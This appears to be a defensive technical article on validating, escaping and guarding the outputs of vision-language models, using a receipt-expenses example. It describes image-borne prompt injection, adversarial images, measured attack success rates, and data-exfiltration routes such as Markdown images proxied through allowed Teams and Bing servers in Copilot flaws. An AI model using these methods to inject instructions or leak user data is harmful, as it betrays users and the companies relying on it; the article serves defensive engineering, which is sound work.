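# Output sanitisation and guardrail layers for systems that consume vision-language model outputs

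## What can go wrong when software acts on a vision-language model's output?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, answer questions about documents and copy the contents of forms into databases. Often nobody reads the text before it reaches a downstream system, meaning software or a machine that acts on it. For example, a browser might display the text, a database might store it, a payment service might send money because of it, or a robot might move.

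*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (Zhu, 2025) describes how an image encoder turns a picture into a series of numbers. The model combines these with the numbers for the user's words. It then generates text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), adding it to the sequence, and repeating until it predicts an end marker. Because the picture and the user's request enter the same calculation, anything in the picture can influence the answer. No step in this process compares the finished text with the picture.

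A wrong sentence in a chat window misinforms one reader, but in a computer-use agent, which operates software by reading the screen, clicking and typing, it can also trigger actions. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that can send email and make purchases, where whoever controls the assistant's text also controls its actions. The security foundation OWASP lists improper output handling among its ten main risks for applications built on language models.

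### The receipt example

In an example expenses system, an employee photographs a receipt, and a VLM returns a record with five fields: merchant, subtotal, tax, total and a free-text note. Software shows the note on a manager's web page, stores the record in a database, and automatically pays any claim under $100.

Suppose the receipt is for a lunch that cost $40.00 plus $3.60 tax. If the model returns a total of $93.60 instead of $43.60, the employee gets $50 too much and nobody reviews the claim. If the note contains program code instead of a remark about lunch, the manager's browser may run it.

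Unexpected text like this can have three causes. The model may misread or invent something, the image may contain an instruction, or someone may have altered the image to change the output. The expenses software receives only the record, which may not show the cause.

### Misreading and invention

Vision-language models make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. For *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 10,656 real receipts, tickets and hotel bills and had models fill in 19 fields for each, such as the date, the tax number and the total. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of filled-in values that are right with the share of values on the page that the model found, and has a maximum of 1. On 2,000 test images, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.74 and GPT-5 scored 0.71. Both did well at putting entries such as dates into a standard form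 (0.91 and 0.87) but badly at lists of purchased items (0.58 and 0.49).

Some of the mistakes were misread digits, such as a 1 read as a 7, and others were invented values. When a receipt showed no invoice number, Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible one, and it sometimes filled in "London" because of a pound sign. Wang and colleagues counted 516 invented values from Gemini 3 Pro. A smaller model they trained on receipts invented 248 but left out 849 values it should have found.

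Models sometimes changed the price of an item, or added a tax line that was not on the receipt, so that the items would add up to the total. This is a particular problem for an expenses system, because a check on the arithmetic would pass such a record.

Models make errors on other documents too. In a test in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that included cheques, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to return every string that looked like a date, producing 686 wrong dates and 304 right ones. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) tested models on handwritten Indian prescriptions. They point out that a dose of 500 in place of 50 looks to the pharmacist exactly like a correct reading, so they count inventions separately from misreadings, and invented drugs separately from invented clinic details. Newer models may well score better, but a wrong total will still look like a correct one.

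### Instructions inside the image

Prompt injection is outside text or image content that the model treats as an instruction. A receipt could contain an instruction to report a different total. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing AI agents, describes a similar invoice fraud, in which a hidden instruction makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account number with the attacker's, and the company pays the wrong party.

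Researchers have measured how often VLMs follow such instructions, which that scenario does not show. Zhu put faint text into photographs of cats and dogs and asked LLaVA-NeXT-72B, an open model from 2024, to name the breed. The model's error rate rose from 9% to as much as 77%. In a preliminary trial, smaller open models could recognise text in an image but did not act on it, so among the models tested, this weakness came with greater ability.

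Some newer models resist these attacks much better. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in documents and showed the documents to ten models as images. They counted how often each model issued the tool call the attacker wanted (a tool call is a structured request that makes another program do something). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never issued it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 55.4% of cases and Grok 4.3 in 64.3%. When the same documents arrived as ordinary text, the rates for Gemini and Grok rose to 98.2% and 100%. The researchers attribute the difference to models learning to follow instructions almost entirely from written text and to treat pictures mainly as something to describe.

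The zeros should be read with caution because the attacks in that comparison came from seven fixed templates. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) used an adaptive attack, in which an automated attacker revised its wording based on the model's replies. The user's own question about the document was unrelated to the attack. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the exact function the attacker specified, with the exact arguments. Attacks succeeded in 47 of 100 cases against both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

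The two studies differ in more than the revising, so their figures are not exactly comparable. But Chen and colleagues also ran their attack without revising, and it worked in only 6% of cases on each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the danger to these two models therefore came from an attacker who could keep trying. Injections developed only on Claude Opus 4.7 still worked on GPT-5.5 in 20% of cases.

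### Altered images

An attacker can also change a model's output by altering an image's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, even if the image contains no words. In early work from 2023, Bailey and colleagues used such images to make LLaVA, an open VLM, write text of the attacker's choice, leak what the user had typed, override its safety training and repeat false statements. Every type of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

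Later open models have not proved more resistant to attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, made four of them produce sentences chosen by the attacker in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, repeated the 2023 attack on LLaVA and three newer open models. Without a defence, it succeeded 83.8% of the time on LLaVA and 90.5% to 95.6% on the others.

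In all three studies, the attacker could work on a copy of the model. The makers of commercial models do not release copies, so an attacker has to prepare the image on open models and hope the effect carries over. Whether the effect carries over depends on what the attacker wants.

- **Changing what the model describes** often works. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report success in 97% of cases for GPT-5, 85% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their bar was low, a similarity of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the model's description and that of the attacker's target picture. Descriptions that matched all three of the target's keywords were much rarer, at 22%, 17% and 13%.
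- **Dictating an exact command** rarely works. Chen and colleagues tried three methods of this kind. None ever got the exact tool call out of GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and the best reached 10% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A false expenses claim probably lies somewhere between the two, since the attacker needs a different total but no working command. *VisInject* (2026) describes a similar in-between case. When asked about an altered shipping bill, a small open model described a payment receipt with invented bank and account details. The attacker's phrase had asked for a card number, but those words never appeared in the response. Such partial effects occurred in only 17 of the paper's 6,615 pairs.

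### Where the layers sit

Developers can place several layers between a model's text and the actions software takes based on it. In the expenses system, a record would pass through them in roughly this order.

1. **Format and value checks**, also known as output validation. The software confirms that the record has its five fields, that the amounts are numbers, and that subtotal and tax add up to the total. A paragraph of text in the total field goes no further. A total of $93.60 passes if the model has also turned the subtotal into $90.00.
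2. **Escaping.** Before the manager's page displays the note, the software rewrites special characters so that the browser treats them as plain text. It may also sanitise the note, which means removing or neutralising any parts that a downstream system could execute. The database needs protection of its own. None of this bears on whether the note is true.
3. **Guard models run by a framework.** A guard model classifies another model's input or output as safe or unsafe. A guardrail framework is the software that runs configured checks, including guard models, before, during and after the call to the VLM. A guard model might flag a receipt with an instruction printed on it, or a note that urges the manager to log in to an unfamiliar site. It is itself a model, and makes its own mistakes.
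4. **Permission limits.** The payment service enforces its own rules, whatever the record contains. It might pay only into the bank account that the company already holds for the employee, refuse automatic payment of $100 or more, and stop after a set number of claims. For its invoice case, *A2AS* suggests an agent that cannot schedule payments at all, and a rule that a person must confirm bank details.

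Each layer also needs a rule for what to do when it fails. Without one, a system may pay the claim if the guard model does not respond in time. A system that fails closed instead holds the payment and passes the claim to the manager.

### Preventing a bad output and limiting what it can do

Defences can make a bad output less likely or limit the harm it does. Nguyen and colleagues propose a defence of the first kind. It works inside the VLM, looking for answers that depend on unusual features of the image. When it finds one, it removes the influence of those features and has the model answer again. Across four kinds of attack, this cut the attacks' average success rate from 86–90% to 0.6% or less. When the researchers designed new images with full knowledge of the defence, attack success on one of the models rose again to as much as 25.8%.

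Even a good preventive measure is less effective against an attacker who can retry. Suppose a defence reduces an attack's success rate to 5%. If twenty attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Permission limits reduce the loss from an attack but don't make the model harder to fool. In the expenses system, a successful attack costs the company less than $100, however well the attacker altered the receipt. The limit on the number of claims matters just as much, because twenty false $99 claims in a day would cost $1,980. Escaping also reduces the harm without making the model harder to fool. The model still writes the harmful code, but the browser shows it to the manager as a line of odd characters instead of running it.

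The format checks and the guard model can stop a record before anything acts on it, but they do not change what the VLM writes. Any bad record they miss reaches the payment service, so the company's worst case depends mainly on what that service will accept.

A robot that acts on a VLM's output can cause a collision, which, unlike a mistaken payment, cannot be reversed. The last layer of protection is a controller that runs separately from the model and uses measurements of the robot and its surroundings. If a commanded movement would bring the arm too close to a person, the controller changes or stops it, whether the model misread a label, followed a sign on the wall or received an altered image. However, the controller enforces only the conditions that engineers have written into it, so one that keeps the arm clear of people will still let the robot hand over the wrong bottle of medicine.

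## What does checking format and values catch?

The expenses software can run most format and value checks in a few lines of code, without another model. Each check catches some bad records that the previous one misses.

### From parsing to value ranges

Developers usually ask for the record in JSON, a text format that stores data as named fields, so the software first tries to parse the reply as JSON. Parsing fails if the reply is missing a bracket, has a sentence before the record or breaks off halfway.

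The software then compares the record with a schema, a machine-readable description of the required fields and the type of each. On the receipt, the merchant and the note must be text and the three amounts must be numbers, so a total of "about ninety dollars" fails. The note can be any text, so program code in it passes, and the software has to escape that code to display it safely.

An allowed list restricts a field to fixed options, such as USD, EUR and GBP for a currency field. Lists also help when a model chooses an action. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), restricting a model to the names of existing tools eliminates malformed output, which makes small models much more accurate. The model can still pick the wrong tool or report dollars as euros.

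Value ranges reject amounts that are impossible or very unlikely, such as a negative total. A range must be wide enough to accept unusual but genuine claims, so it also accepts some errors. If the company reimburses hotel bills of up to $10,000, an incorrect lunch total of $9,072 is within the range.

Checks can also reject correct values. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models with a schema in which every identifier had to begin with a letter. A GPT-5.6 model failed the check because it made an identifier from the name of a building, 888 7th Avenue, which starts with a digit. The same rule for merchants would reject 7-Eleven. Length limits also caused failures, including 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which disappeared when Verma applied higher limits to the same replies.

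### Checking amounts against each other and against the card

Suppose a receipt shows a subtotal of $84.00, tax of $6.72 and a total of $90.72. The model might drop the decimal point from the total. It might also misread the subtotal as $48.00 and report a tax and total to match.

| Record (subtotal, tax, total) | All three are numbers | Subtotal + tax = total | Total matches card transaction |
|---|---|---|---|
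| 84.00, 6.72, 90.72 (correct) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 84.00, 6.72, 9072 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 48.00, 3.84, 51.84 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the card transaction exposes the error in the third record. Checking the tax rate would not, because the rate is 8% in both the true and the false version. Without the card transaction, the employee would get $38.88 too little.

Wang and colleagues, who observed models adjusting amounts in this way, also found that further training made their model's arithmetic more consistent. The model may be reading the numbers better, but if it has learned to make sums come out right, a correct sum is weaker evidence that it read them correctly.

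Developers have to decide how exact the sum must be and what to do when a number is missing. The invoice checks in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) allow a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which on this receipt is about 45 cents. They skip an equation if any of its fields is empty. That is risky for automatic payments, because if the model leaves out the tax, the check doesn't run. The expenses software should send a record with a missing number to the manager.

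Some numbers have a built-in check. An IBAN, the international format for bank account numbers, includes two digits calculated from the rest, so a misread digit normally makes the check fail. A valid account number belonging to an attacker still passes, so the software must also compare it with the number the company already has on file.

The card transaction is also useful because it does not come from the image. However, it confirms only the total, may include a tip that the receipt lacks, and does not exist for cash purchases. Without an outside record, the software can still get a second reading of the page. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, use text-recognition software to look for the extracted value on the page, and ask a second VLM to extract it independently. Either check might reveal that $51.84 appears nowhere on the receipt, but neither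 would help if the receipt itself were forged.

### How constrained decoding works

The checks above run after the model finishes, whereas constrained decoding prevents it from writing a record in the wrong form. Developers convert the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of characters the record may contain. Each time the model generates a token, the software excludes any that would break those rules.

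1. The model calculates a probability p(t) for every token t that it could write next.
2. The software works out which tokens the grammar permits after the text so far. It sets m(t) to 1 for those tokens and to 0 for all others.
3. It multiplies p(t) by m(t), which reduces the probability of every forbidden token to zero. It then divides by the sum of what remains, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

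   p′(t) = p(t)·m(t) / Σ p(s)·m(s)

   The sum runs over all tokens s.
4. The software picks the next token using the new probabilities.

Suppose the model has reached the total on the receipt above. It gives a probability of 0.5 to "51", 0.2 to "90", 0.2 to a dollar sign and 0.1 to the word "about". The grammar permits only digits here, so only "51" and "90" remain. Dividing their probabilities by their sum, 0.7, raises "51" to 0.71 and "90" to 0.29. Both are now more likely, but the wrong token, "51", is still two and a half times as likely as the correct one, "90".

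Every token fits the grammar, and the reply can end only when the record is complete, so a finished record always has the right form. But the mask depends only on the grammar and the text so far, not on the receipt, so it doesn't ensure that the values are correct.

The guarantee also fails if generation stops early. If the reply reaches its maximum length before the closing bracket, the record is incomplete and the parser should reject it. Developers still need the later checks because, as Verma points out, providers support different parts of the schema language, and the language can't express a rule that compares fields, such as the sum.

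Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that the masking cannot make a correct answer less likely, provided that the answer satisfies the grammar and that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. The probability of a complete answer under the constraint is its original probability divided by the total probability of the permitted tokens (0.7 in the example) at every step. No total is greater than 1, so the division never lowers the answer's probability.

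That last condition is easy to break with receipts. If the schema requires a number for the tax and the receipt shows none, the grammar rules out the correct answer and the model has to make up a number. A schema that accepts an empty value avoids this.

### How often well-formed records are wrong

Several benchmarks have measured form and content separately. *SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave models almost 1,800 images of screens, documents, charts and everyday scenes, each with its own schema. *VAREX* (Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,777 US government forms filled in by computer, so the correct value for each field was known. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) used 209 document images but gave models text already extracted from them, so its figures leave out mistakes the models would have made in reading the images.

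| Benchmark | Model | Outputs that follow the schema | Fields correct | Records entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.7% | 71.5% | 11.4% |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96.4% | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Singh and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 99.5% | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 54.6% | 10.1% |
| Barzelay and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not given | 98.0% | 82.8% |
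| Barzelay and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 2B | 44% | 34.2% | 29.3% |

The field scores differ so much partly because the government forms are clean single pages with typed values, while many of Feng and colleagues' images need interpretation. The table also counts only exact matches, although Feng and colleagues found that some "wrong" answers meant the same as the reference answer. Newer models will probably do better on all three.

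Even at 98% accuracy per field, about one in ten five-field receipts would contain an error if errors were independent (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Poor images make errors much more common for some models. When Barzelay and colleagues reduced image width and height to a quarter of the original, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy dropped only to 96.3%, but GPT-4o's fell from 94.8% to 65.7%.

Format checks catch a much larger share of errors from some small models than from larger ones. Qwen3-VL 2B often returned a copy of the schema, or wrapped correct values in parts of it. On the forms where it followed the schema, it got 91.5% of the fields right. The larger models rarely make these formatting mistakes, so most of their errors are wrong values in valid records.

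Very large schemas are an exception. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on filling in 369 fields from company financial reports supplied as PDFs. None produced a valid record. In another of the five document types, 90% of outputs were valid but only 12.5% of the fields passed.

### Whether format requirements reduce accuracy

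Requiring a model to write JSON or another set format can make its answers less accurate. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested JSON and three other formats on mathematics, science and logic questions. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. When constrained decoding was also used, the loss was 2.3 to 8.7 points.

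Most of the loss in accuracy came from asking the model for a particular format. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one even without constrained decoding. Accuracy mostly recovered when the model first answered freely and then put its answer into the required format.

Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no performance when the prompt asked for a format. However, GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59.4 points when the researchers enforced XML. Enforcing JSON did not lower it.

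Nguyen, Silva and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained answers to the same prompt, in the same format, on mathematics and word puzzles. The constrained answers were generally as good or better. Most of the improvement came from rules about the answer itself, such as requiring four letters when the puzzle had a four-letter solution. Those rules raised accuracy by up to 17.4%.

The evidence from images is less encouraging. Feng and colleagues compared OpenAI's and Google's structured-output modes with detailed instructions in the prompt, on about 1,200 images. For all six models, field accuracy was 1.7 to 5.1 points lower in the structured mode. The mode raised GPT-4o's schema compliance from 92.4% to 99.7% but lowered GPT-5's from 99.7% to 95.0%. The comparison does not separate the decoder's effect from the prompt's.

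The effect of constrained decoding can vary widely between models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), it raised one weak model's accuracy from 0% to 75% but lowered the accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a much larger model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. A company would have to test its own model on its own receipts before relying on a structured mode.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a constraint does harm when it turns a visible format failure into a valid but wrong decision. In the expenses system, the parser rejects a garbled record but passes a well-formed record with a wrong total to the payment service.

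### When asking again helps

When a record fails a check, the software can return it to the model with the error message and ask for another attempt. Verma tested this on text questions, with three steps in each run and up to three retries per step. Of 973 runs, 948 completed all the steps. Verma checked only whether the replies followed the schema, not whether their contents were right.

Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 24 of the 25 runs that failed. All 475 of its first attempts were invalid because it put formatting marks around the record, which the parser did not accept. Retries repaired 451 of them. In the other 24, one field was also too long, but the first error message reported only the parsing problem. In 23 of these, the model had one attempt left when a message first reported the length, and it exceeded the limit again. Verma suggests removing the formatting marks before validation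 so that the first message reports the underlying error, but has not tested this.

A retry needs to give the model new information. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, the same input produces the same reply. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) therefore recommends telling the model what failed, limiting the number of attempts and stopping as soon as it repeats itself. A person or a stronger model then takes over.

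Specific error messages can help a model correct its output. In an example from *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a model playing a text adventure game planned to open a chest that was already open. The software returned the faulty command, its position and a list of available commands. The model changed its plan and reached the goal.

Retrying is riskier when the numbers don't add up than when a bracket is missing. The model can fix the sum by reading the receipt again or by changing a number to make the total work, and the checks can't distinguish between the two. Each retry also gives a wrong record another chance to pass. At the retry limit, the software should therefore reject the claim or send it to the manager with the original image, rather than pay a claim that still fails the checks.

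### Leaving doubtful fields to a person

A record can pass every check and still be doubtful, for example because the photograph is blurred. The software can give each field a confidence score, accept those that reach a threshold and leave the rest to the manager. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) describes the outcome with two quantities. Coverage is the share of predictions that the software accepts, and selective risk is the average error among those it accepts. If c is the confidence score and t the threshold, then for errors that are simply right or wrong:

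coverage(t) = P(c ≥ t)

risk(t) = P(error | c ≥ t)

A higher threshold reduces coverage and, if the score is reliable, also reduces risk. An error rate means little without its coverage, because software that accepts almost nothing can have a very low error rate. Developers should choose the threshold using one set of documents and measure the error on another, or the result will look better than it is. Guard models need thresholds of a similar kind.

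A model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether a field is correct. Jin and colleagues at the Singaporean bank OCBC had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite report their confidence in each field. They measured how often a correct field got a higher confidence score than a wrong one, and the results ranged from 0.55 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking each model five times and counting how often its answers matched was no better, because the model often gave the same wrong value all five times. In one case, Gemini confused the sender of a document with the customer and reported a confidence of about 95%.

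The researchers built a better score from several signals, including the sharpness of the print, whether the value was in its usual place for that layout, whether it passed the checks on types and sums, and whether the second VLM agreed. The score ranked fields correctly 92% to almost 100% of the time. The checks on types and sums added little because most of the wrong values were well formed.

On real invoices, where the two VLMs got 52% and 54% of fields right, the software could accept 28.1% of fields with an error rate of at most 5%. It could accept 49.4% at an error limit of 10% and 66.5% at 20%. With the models' own confidence scores, it could accept no more than 1.6% at the 10% limit. On synthetic invoices, which were easier, it could accept 68.4% of fields at the 5% limit.

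An error rate of 5% is still one wrong field in twenty, which is a lot if the field is the amount to pay. It is also an average, so the rate can be higher for totals than for merchant names. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) notes that statistical methods can control the error rate for a group of cases but cannot give an exact guarantee for each case. The company could therefore set a stricter threshold for totals but could not promise that any particular total was right.

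These error limits also hold only if new documents resemble the ones used to set the threshold, an assumption that an attacker can deliberately break. A forged receipt may get a high score because it is sharp, follows a familiar layout and adds up.

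## How is model text made safe for browsers, databases and shells?

The format checks in the expenses system accept any text in the receipt's note, including program code. Whether the code runs depends on where the software sends the note. Browsers, databases and shells (programs that carry out typed commands) each treat a different set of characters as part of a command.

The central rule in OWASP's entry on improper output handling (LLM05:2025) is to treat the model like any other user, so that its replies get the same checks as text a stranger types into a web form. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the reply. With a VLM, that might be the person who printed a receipt the model reads. If software trusts the reply, that person gains indirect access to whatever the software can do.

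The entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition, the largest drop on the list, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a web security company. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The entry now also covers text sent to terminals and programs that automatically fetch outside content mentioned in a reply.

### Escaping the receipt's note

Suppose the model returns this note:

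```
Lunch with the <b>R&D</b> team
```

In HTML, the language of web pages, angle brackets enclose tags, and the `<b>` tag starts bold type. If the software inserts the note into the manager's page unchanged, "R&D" appears in bold. That does no harm, but other tags can load an image or run code. An attack that runs code in another person's page is called cross-site scripting. The code would run while the manager was logged in, so it might be able to approve claims.

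Escaping replaces each special character with a code that stands for it:

```
Lunch with the &lt;b&gt;R&amp;D&lt;/b&gt; team
```

The browser displays `&lt;` as a left angle bracket but does not start a tag there, so the manager sees the original note, brackets included, and nothing turns bold. The software has to replace the ampersands before the brackets. Otherwise, it would also change the ampersand in every new `&lt;`, and the manager would see the codes instead of the brackets.

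Many web frameworks escape text automatically, but a developer may switch this off to display headings and bold type in the model's replies. The software then needs a sanitiser that removes every tag not on a short list of permitted ones.

A content security policy (CSP) gives some protection if the escaping or the sanitiser fails. The web server sends the policy with a page, and it lists the sources from which the browser may load scripts, images and other content. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend blocking everything by default and allowing only the sources that the application needs. The policy for the manager's page could allow images only from the company's own server and forbid scripts inside the page's text, so the browser would not run a script that got in through the note.

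### Why the destination matters

HTML escaping makes text safe only for use in HTML. Suppose the receipt comes from a restaurant called Joe's Bar & Grill, and the software uses the name in several places.

| Where the name goes | What happens if the software inserts it unchanged | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a web page | This name displays correctly, but one containing tags could change the page | HTML escaping: `Joe&#39;s Bar &amp; Grill` |
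| A value in a web address | The ampersand ends the value, leaving "Joe's Bar" | Percent-encoding: `Joe%27s%20Bar%20%26%20Grill` |
| A database query | The apostrophe ends the text early and the query fails | A parameterised query, with the name unchanged |
| A shell command | The apostrophe opens a quotation that never closes, and the command fails | A fixed command, with the name as a separate argument |

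Escaping text for the wrong destination can be worse than not escaping it. HTML escaping can turn `Joe's` into `Joe&#39;s`, which contains a semicolon, and semicolons separate commands in a shell. If a database stores the HTML version, a spreadsheet made from its records would also show `Joe&#39;s`. Developers should therefore store the original name and escape it for its destination each time the software uses it.

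Links need a further check. HTML escaping stops a link's address from adding tags to the page but does not change where the link leads. Some addresses run code instead of opening a page, so the software should accept only those that begin with `https://` or another approved prefix.

### Databases, shells and files

SQL is the language in which most business software sends commands to a database. If the software builds a command by joining pieces of text, a value from the receipt can become part of the command, which is known as SQL injection. A parameterised query prevents this by leaving gaps for the values:

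```
INSERT INTO claims (merchant, note) VALUES (?, ?)
```

The software sends the database a command with placeholders, and sends the merchant and the note separately as values. The database works out what the command does without looking at the values, so the values cannot alter the command. Placeholders can stand only for values, not for table or column names. If the model chooses which column to sort a report by, the software should check that choice against a list of allowed columns.

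Parameterised queries make the database treat model text as data, so they do not help when the model writes the whole command. Some applications, for example, use a model to turn users' plain-language questions into SQL. In one of OWASP's examples, a user asks such an application to delete every table, and it does. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running model-written SQL directly. It is safer to have the model choose from a few options, such as a date range and a category, and let ordinary code build the query. Restricting the database account's permissions also reduces the damage a harmful query can do.

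The safest approach to shells is to avoid using one. If the expenses software needs another program to convert the photograph to a PDF, it can start that program directly and pass the merchant's name as a separate argument, so no shell interprets the name. The program might still treat a name that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the software also has to mark where the options end.

Some products have to run code that the model writes, for example to draw a chart. They should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that has no access to the company's files or network and stops the code after a set time. The sandbox limits what a harmful program can reach, though the code may still be incorrect.

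File names cause a similar problem. If the software names each image after the merchant, a receipt from a shop called Pizza 24/7 makes it look for a folder called "Pizza 24", because a slash separates folders. An attacker could use the same rule to make the software read or overwrite a file elsewhere on the server. Before opening anything, the software can check that the full path lies inside the receipts folder. A simpler fix is to name the file after the claim number, which does not come from the model.

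### Leaks through images and links

Chat assistants often format their replies in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. The application converts the Markdown into a web page, and the developer wants some of that markup to take effect. Markdown identifies an image by its web address, which the browser requests as soon as the reply appears. Microsoft (2025) describes how an attacker can use that request to steal data.

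Suppose the manager can ask an assistant about the month's claims, and one receipt contains a hidden instruction that makes the model add an image to its answer. The image's address points to the attacker's server and contains employees' bank details. When the browser requests the image, it sends the details to the server as part of the address. This happens without the manager clicking on anything, and the manager may see only a broken picture.

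A link can carry the same data, but someone normally has to click it. Messaging apps that show previews are an exception, because they open the link automatically. The security company PromptArmor found that the AI agent OpenClaw was exposed to this kind of leak in Telegram by default.

Escaping the address does not stop these leaks, because the address is valid and the application is designed to load images. Displaying the whole reply as plain text would stop the image from loading and is the best choice for the receipt's note. An assistant that needs formatting can leave out images from other sites. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes this rule in the Gemini assistant, which also uses Google's list of dangerous sites to find and remove suspicious links.

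A developer who wants to show outside images can use a content security policy (CSP) to allow images only from listed sites. The browser won't request images from any other site, so data hidden in an image's address can't reach one that way. Microsoft calls this kind of control deterministic because it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, whatever the model writes. A classifier that looks for suspicious text is probabilistic and will miss some attacks.

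OpenAI uses a more flexible rule for ChatGPT. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, ChatGPT freely loads an address only if OpenAI's web crawler has already found it or the user has typed it. An address newly made up by the model to carry someone's bank details would not be in the crawler's index. Small amounts of information can still leak, and OpenAI describes the check as one layer among several.

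Each route by which data can leave an application needs its own control. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes a flaw that let an attacker obtain a user's saved information and location through Gemini's web browsing. Google's protections against leaks through images did not cover the browsing tool, and Google has since blocked this route too.

### Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using an employee's emails, files and messages. Researchers found image leaks in it in both 2025 and 2026, although Microsoft had several controls in place.

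Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the earlier flaw, CVE-2025-32711. An attacker only had to send the employee an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could add an image to its answer with confidential data in the address. Anything available to the model in that conversation could leak, including the chat history and internal files. Three controls failed:

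- A classifier that should have caught injected instructions let the email through.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every way of writing them in Markdown.
- The CSP blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted only Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data on.

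Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the details became public, and told the researchers that it had not affected any customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes the overlooked kind of link, along with embedded images, from outside content. Companies can now also reportedly stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another flaw, CVE-2026-42824. This one required the employee to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. An attacker could then obtain email contents, including security codes, as well as meeting details and company files.

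Copilot neutralised HTML in an answer only once the answer was complete. While the answer was still appearing word by word, the browser treated the unfinished text as HTML and requested the image, so the data had gone before the protection took effect. The CSP allowed the request because it went to Bing, whose image search fetched the outside address. Microsoft has patched the flaw, although Varonis does not explain what the patch changed. Varonis advises developers to sanitise text when the browser displays it, which for a streamed answer means sanitising each piece as it arrives.

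The allowed list that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. Blocking the Teams route would not have closed the Bing route, so the developers needed to check how every listed site handled requests. A similar oversight affected Superhuman AI, an email assistant. Willison (2026) reports that the assistant's CSP allowed images from a Google address that also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent in a request. Before Superhuman fixed the flaw, an attacker could use it to collect the contents of dozens of emails, including medical and financial ones.

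A list of allowed servers is safest when every server on it only delivers fixed files, without fetching other addresses or saving what it receives. Reddy and Gujral also suggest loading images through a company server that accepts only addresses it has signed in advance. They expect this to block leaks like EchoLeak, but they worked from public reports and did not test it.

### Invisible characters

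Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some invisible characters. Microsoft warns that attackers can use them to hide instructions from a reader. They can also cause problems in a model's output, and HTML escaping leaves them in place because they have no special meaning in HTML.

If "Joe's Bar & Grill" contains an invisible character in one record but not in another, the two names look identical to the manager but the software treats them as different, so a check for duplicate claims could miss the second one. Other characters reverse the direction of the text, so the manager sees it in a different order from the one stored. The software can remove most such characters from a merchant's name before comparing or displaying it. It should not remove all of them everywhere, because Persian and some other languages need certain invisible characters for correct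 spelling.

Terminals, the text windows in which many programmers use AI assistants, also act on control characters. According to MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, sequences of these characters can clear the screen, create a fake prompt or, in some terminals, run code. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that many language models can write the character that begins such a sequence. A program that displays model text in a terminal should remove control characters other than line breaks and tabs.

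### Why escaping cannot protect the model itself

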